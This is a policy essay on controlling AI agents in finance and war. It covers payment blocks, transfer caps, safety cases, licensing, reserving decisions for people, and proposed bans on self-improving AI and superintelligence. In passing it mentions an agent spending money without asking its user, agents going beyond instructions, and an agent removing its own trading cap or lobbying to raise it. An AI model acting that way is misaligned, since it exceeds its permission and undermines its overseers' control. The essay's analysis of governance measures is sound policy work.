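Another proposal is to control AI agents through their access to money. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, makes it in a post on the Bank's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* The views are his own. He points out that an AI running in several countries' data centres may have no single off switch, but most payments pass through a few banks and card networks. These firms already block criminals and people under sanctions. If they also cut off a misbehaving agent, it could do little in the wider economy.

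Denton suggests that agents' accounts could require registration, with limits on how much the agents spend or what they buy. He cites an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without first asking its user, a journalist. Banks could flag unusual payments, and authorities could prepare powers to cut agents off in dangerous situations. Authorities could loosen the limits later if agents proved safe. Agents might use cryptocurrency to get round the controls, but Denton notes that they would usually still have to exchange it for ordinary money eventually.

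Blocking an AI agent's payments would be a poor way to stop it from trading in an emergency. US share trades settle on the next business day, so the agent could still sell shares minutes after the block. A fund's agent also trades through the fund's own accounts, and freezing those would leave the fund unable to pay the sellers for what it had already bought. It is easier to remove an agent's access to a separate account, such as the ones Robinhood provides, while leaving the customer in control of the money.

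Caps on transfers by AI agents look more promising against fast bank runs. Suppose agents control $2 billion of deposits at a bank that has $1.5 billion in cash. If they could move at most a quarter of that money each day, the bank's cash would cover three days of withdrawals, giving it time to borrow the rest. The cap would apply only to agents, so customers could still log in and move their money themselves.

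### Whether trading agents need new rules

Brokers already have to check orders, whether a person, a simple program or an LLM places them. Wang and Saxena note that the academic trading agents they reviewed fall below the standard already required of ordinary algorithms, so regulators could improve matters by enforcing existing rules. However, the EU's rules apply to investment firms and presumably wouldn't cover a private investor's own agent. Existing checks on individual orders also aren't designed to detect 400 customers making the same mistake.

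Halts can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A fund that has to repay a lender by three o'clock can't sell its shares during a halt, so it may sell bonds instead and spread the fall to the bond market. Wang and Saxena tested a milder version of this problem by making the bad news true, so that the share was worth 8% less. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. But none of these investors needed cash urgently, and the freeze let other buyers keep trading, which a full halt would not.

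A pause in one market may also shift trading to others that are still open. In May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges didn't, and some orders went to markets with fewer buyers. US exchanges now pause trading in a share at the same time. They can't pause trading in a similar share abroad or in a cryptocurrency, and an AI agent can switch markets faster than a person can.

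Requiring traders to use different AI models, so that their errors are less correlated, could be expensive and achieve little. Some firms would have to pay for a model they consider worse, and capable models from different companies may still make similar mistakes. When Wang and Saxena divided 400 agents among three companies' models, the fake headline still caused a crash in every run. In the outside crash, the mixture reduced the price drop from 17.3% to 12.8%, because one of the three models doesn't sell just because prices are falling.

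Varying the timing of decisions was cheaper and prevented more of the crashes caused by the fake headline. When each of 400 agents decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs, because the orders no longer arrived so close together. With 600 agents, the share rose back to 97%. A broker could easily spread out its customers' orders like this, but each customer would rather be among the first to sell.

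## Proposals to limit the AI systems themselves

A broker can spread out its customers' orders without knowing why their AI agents want to sell, but human approval helps only if the person approving can tell a good decision from a bad one. Some critics therefore think that rules on how people use AI are not enough. They argue that until someone can check a superhuman system's judgement, developers should not build it, or at least nobody should give it authority.

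Most supporters of the strictest proposals are worried about more than honest mistakes. Bernie Sanders, a US senator who wants to ban superintelligence, told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced AI if their leaders admit they are losing control, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He listed the global financial system among the things at risk, but his main fear is AI that escapes human control. A law written for that danger may not suit mistaken military strikes and financial trades.

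### Safety cases

The mildest proposal is to require a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case for targeting software might claim that fewer than one in 10,000 of the fixed sites the software lists will be civilian. The army would have to show that its records are current, that its test sites resemble those in the coming war, and that reviewers catch a known share of planted errors.

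Safety cases mainly address the third of the five claims in the opening argument, that testing and human review will miss some errors. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to spot outdated intelligence, which Palantir considered the military's job. Anyone writing a safety case would have had to say who checked for outdated intelligence and how well the check worked.

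But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. People may be tempted to make the same assumption about an AI system with a long record of good advice.

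A long safety case can also fail at many points. If it rests on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. For some uses, the necessary evidence doesn't exist. No peacetime test, for example, can show how a system would judge a nuclear crisis. There is good reason to require a safety case for that use, because an honest one would fail for lack of evidence.

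### Licences

A safety case does little if nobody has the power to reject it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would have a federal agency publish standards for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams reports that the standards would be voluntary. Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission to train or release its most capable models. This addresses the fifth claim, that present safeguards are too weak, by giving someone outside the company the power to refuse.

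Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill under which a new agency would license both the training and deployment of AI systems. Independent auditors would work inside each leading AI company and report to the agency. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a similar permit system in their bill. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which systems count as "advanced" and could adjust the threshold over time. That would help the rules keep up with the technology but also give one official great power over an industry.

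Anthropic has reportedly offered lawmakers a much narrower draft. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), it would let the government act against an advanced model only if the model posed an imminent, catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Under licensing, the company must show that its model is safe, but this draft would seem to require the government to show that the model is dangerous. This is hard to show when the danger is a hidden flaw, because the flaw looks harmless until it causes a serious error.

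A licence for a model also gives little evidence of how well it performs a particular task. The same model can draft emails and rank military targets, and a regulator may approve it for general release without ever testing it on satellite images.

### Decisions reserved for people

A legislature could instead let companies build what they like but forbid anyone to hand specified decisions over to AI. The best-known examples are the pledges by nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. A ban could also cover approving a strike on a building or selling more than a set share of a pension fund. Such a ban addresses the first claim, that people will give AI a large part in these decisions. If it covers irreversible decisions, it also addresses the fourth, that some errors will do irreparable damage. Lawmakers could exempt decisions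 where waiting for a person is more dangerous, such as shooting down a missile.

A person can keep the decision in name only, a problem European data-protection law has dealt with in lending. Since 2018 the law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to have software alone decide matters such as a loan application. A lender might get round this by having an employee sign off on whatever the software's credit score implies. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing the score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

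That law doesn't cover armies, but the court's reasoning would apply well to them. If officers spend 20 seconds on each recommendation and accept nearly all of them, the software is making the decision. A ban based on this reasoning would also cover systems that only give advice, although someone would have to measure how often officers disagree with the system and how often they are right to do so.

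### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI that designs better AI, which then designs something better still. A ban on it would delay systems more capable than people, which would address the first claim for as long as the delay lasted and give testers more time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research (cited in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026).

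Suppose evaluators need six months to examine a model. If a new version comes out every six months, they finish just as the model is replaced. If the pace doubles to one every three months, the model is two versions behind by the time they finish.

Khanna's ban would last until federal safeguards existed and the new agency approved the work. It would also cover models that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls without human involvement. Casar has called for a "skinny bill" on self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

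It is hard to say what such a law should forbid. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write software and run experiments, so banning all such use would stop much of their ordinary work. If the law banned only research that no person had approved, a company could comply by having an engineer approve everything.

### Banning superintelligence

The strictest proposal is to ban superintelligence, which roughly means general superhuman AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

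Neither the scientific condition nor the public one has a threshold, such as the share of scientists who must agree. The public condition is far from being met in the United States, where about two in three people see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). The scientific condition is more relevant to errors, but scientists could agree that a system was controllable without knowing how often it would misjudge an enemy.

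Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, goes further because its ban has no end date. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

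The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal:

- The system has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks".
- The system is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

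The first definition covers much more than general superhuman AI, because a system would only have to match people, and only across "a broad range" of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already do.

Another list in the bill makes this problem worse. The libertarian magazine Reason points out that the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves have said today's models can do. Another of the six is the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call. That could cover a trading program that taught itself to spoof, and perhaps any language model able to bluff in a wargame.

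A ban that worked would completely answer the first claim, since nobody can give authority to a system that doesn't exist. It would not prevent errors by less capable systems, which made every error described so far in a real war or market. A system that outperformed every human trader but could do nothing else would also fall outside the main definition.

*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that the idea is gaining support among rising progressives. But Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill, and President Trump could veto it. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he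 opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Rivals and lost benefits

Trump objects that AI is a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said that week. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary and wants a federal AI agency, but he thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that it falls behind.

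The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said something similar about slowing down, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

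If every developer would rather stop as long as the others do, they need proof that the others have stopped, and inspections might provide it. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which is easier to find than a changed setting in a robot boat. If each developer would rather be the only one still going, an agreement will last only as long as cheating is easy to detect and has serious consequences. Trump's remark suggests he sees the contest in the second way.

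A ban would also give up whatever good a superhuman system could do, such as finding the schools on a target list. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Sanders admits that the fears may be misplaced but "would rather be safe than sorry". That only partly answers the objection, because people may die of errors or diseases that a better system would have caught. A pause gives up less than a permanent ban, and is most useful if researchers spend the time learning how to check these systems.

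Marcus prefers a rule suggested by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Developers could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. They could build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee those systems. This amounts to a safety case backed by a licence. The rule doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, though someone would still have to decide what counts as high assurance.

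### Whether liability and sector rules are enough

Many opponents of new AI laws think existing laws are enough. They argue that courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and that each industry's regulators know its dangers better than a new AI department would. This view is strongest in finance, where money can make up for most losses and brokers must already check every order.

Liability works less well when an error could cost more than the company owns. Suppose a trading firm worth $500 million has a 1% chance each year of an error that costs other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than $500 million, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. It would refuse to spend $50 million a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $200 million a year in expected harm.

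Khanna's bill would require AI companies to carry extensive liability insurance before they release a model. If trading firms had to carry similar insurance, an insurer covering the full $20 billion would charge this firm at least $200 million a year, which is much more than the $50 million. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, and there are none for an error that has never happened.

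Liability hardly applies in war. US law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not over wartime combat or for injuries suffered in a foreign country. The exception for foreign injuries is enough to exclude the families in Minab.

### Limiting capability or limiting authority

A command post might have a list of 1,000 fixed sites to strike, ten of them civilian. An older AI model would spot five of the ten, and a new one would spot nine. A limit on capability that ruled out the new model would leave five civilian sites on the list instead of one. A limit on authority could let the army use the new model to send sites back for a second look, but not to add sites or approve strikes. On these figures, limiting authority is better than limiting capability.

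On the third night of the war, the staff fall behind, so the commander lets every site the model hasn't sent back go ahead without further review. If the model has sent back about 60, it has in effect approved the other 940, although nobody has changed the software. The commander would have been less tempted to do this with the older model, which everyone knew was unreliable.

An AI agent might manage $2 billion of bonds for a trading desk, with permission to sell up to $20 million a day without a trader's approval. If it believes a false report and decides to sell everything, selling at 3% below the right price loses $600,000 on the first day, and the traders have that day to notice. A much less capable program without a cap could do far more damage, as Knight Capital's router did in 2012.

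A cap on how much each agent can trade doesn't help if 400 funds use similar agents that act on the same report. Together they could sell $8 billion of bonds in a day without any agent exceeding its cap. Banning more capable agents might not help either, since simple ones can also react in the same way as each other.

The agent could also ask the trader to approve a larger sale, and a more capable agent would write a more persuasive request, whether or not it was right. It might also find a way to remove the cap, since some of OpenAI's agents have already gone beyond their instructions. Limits on authority therefore become harder to enforce as systems become more capable, which is the best argument for limiting capability as well. A broker can at least enforce a sales cap with a separate program that the agent can't reach, but a commander reading a persuasive recommendation has no such program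 to rely on.
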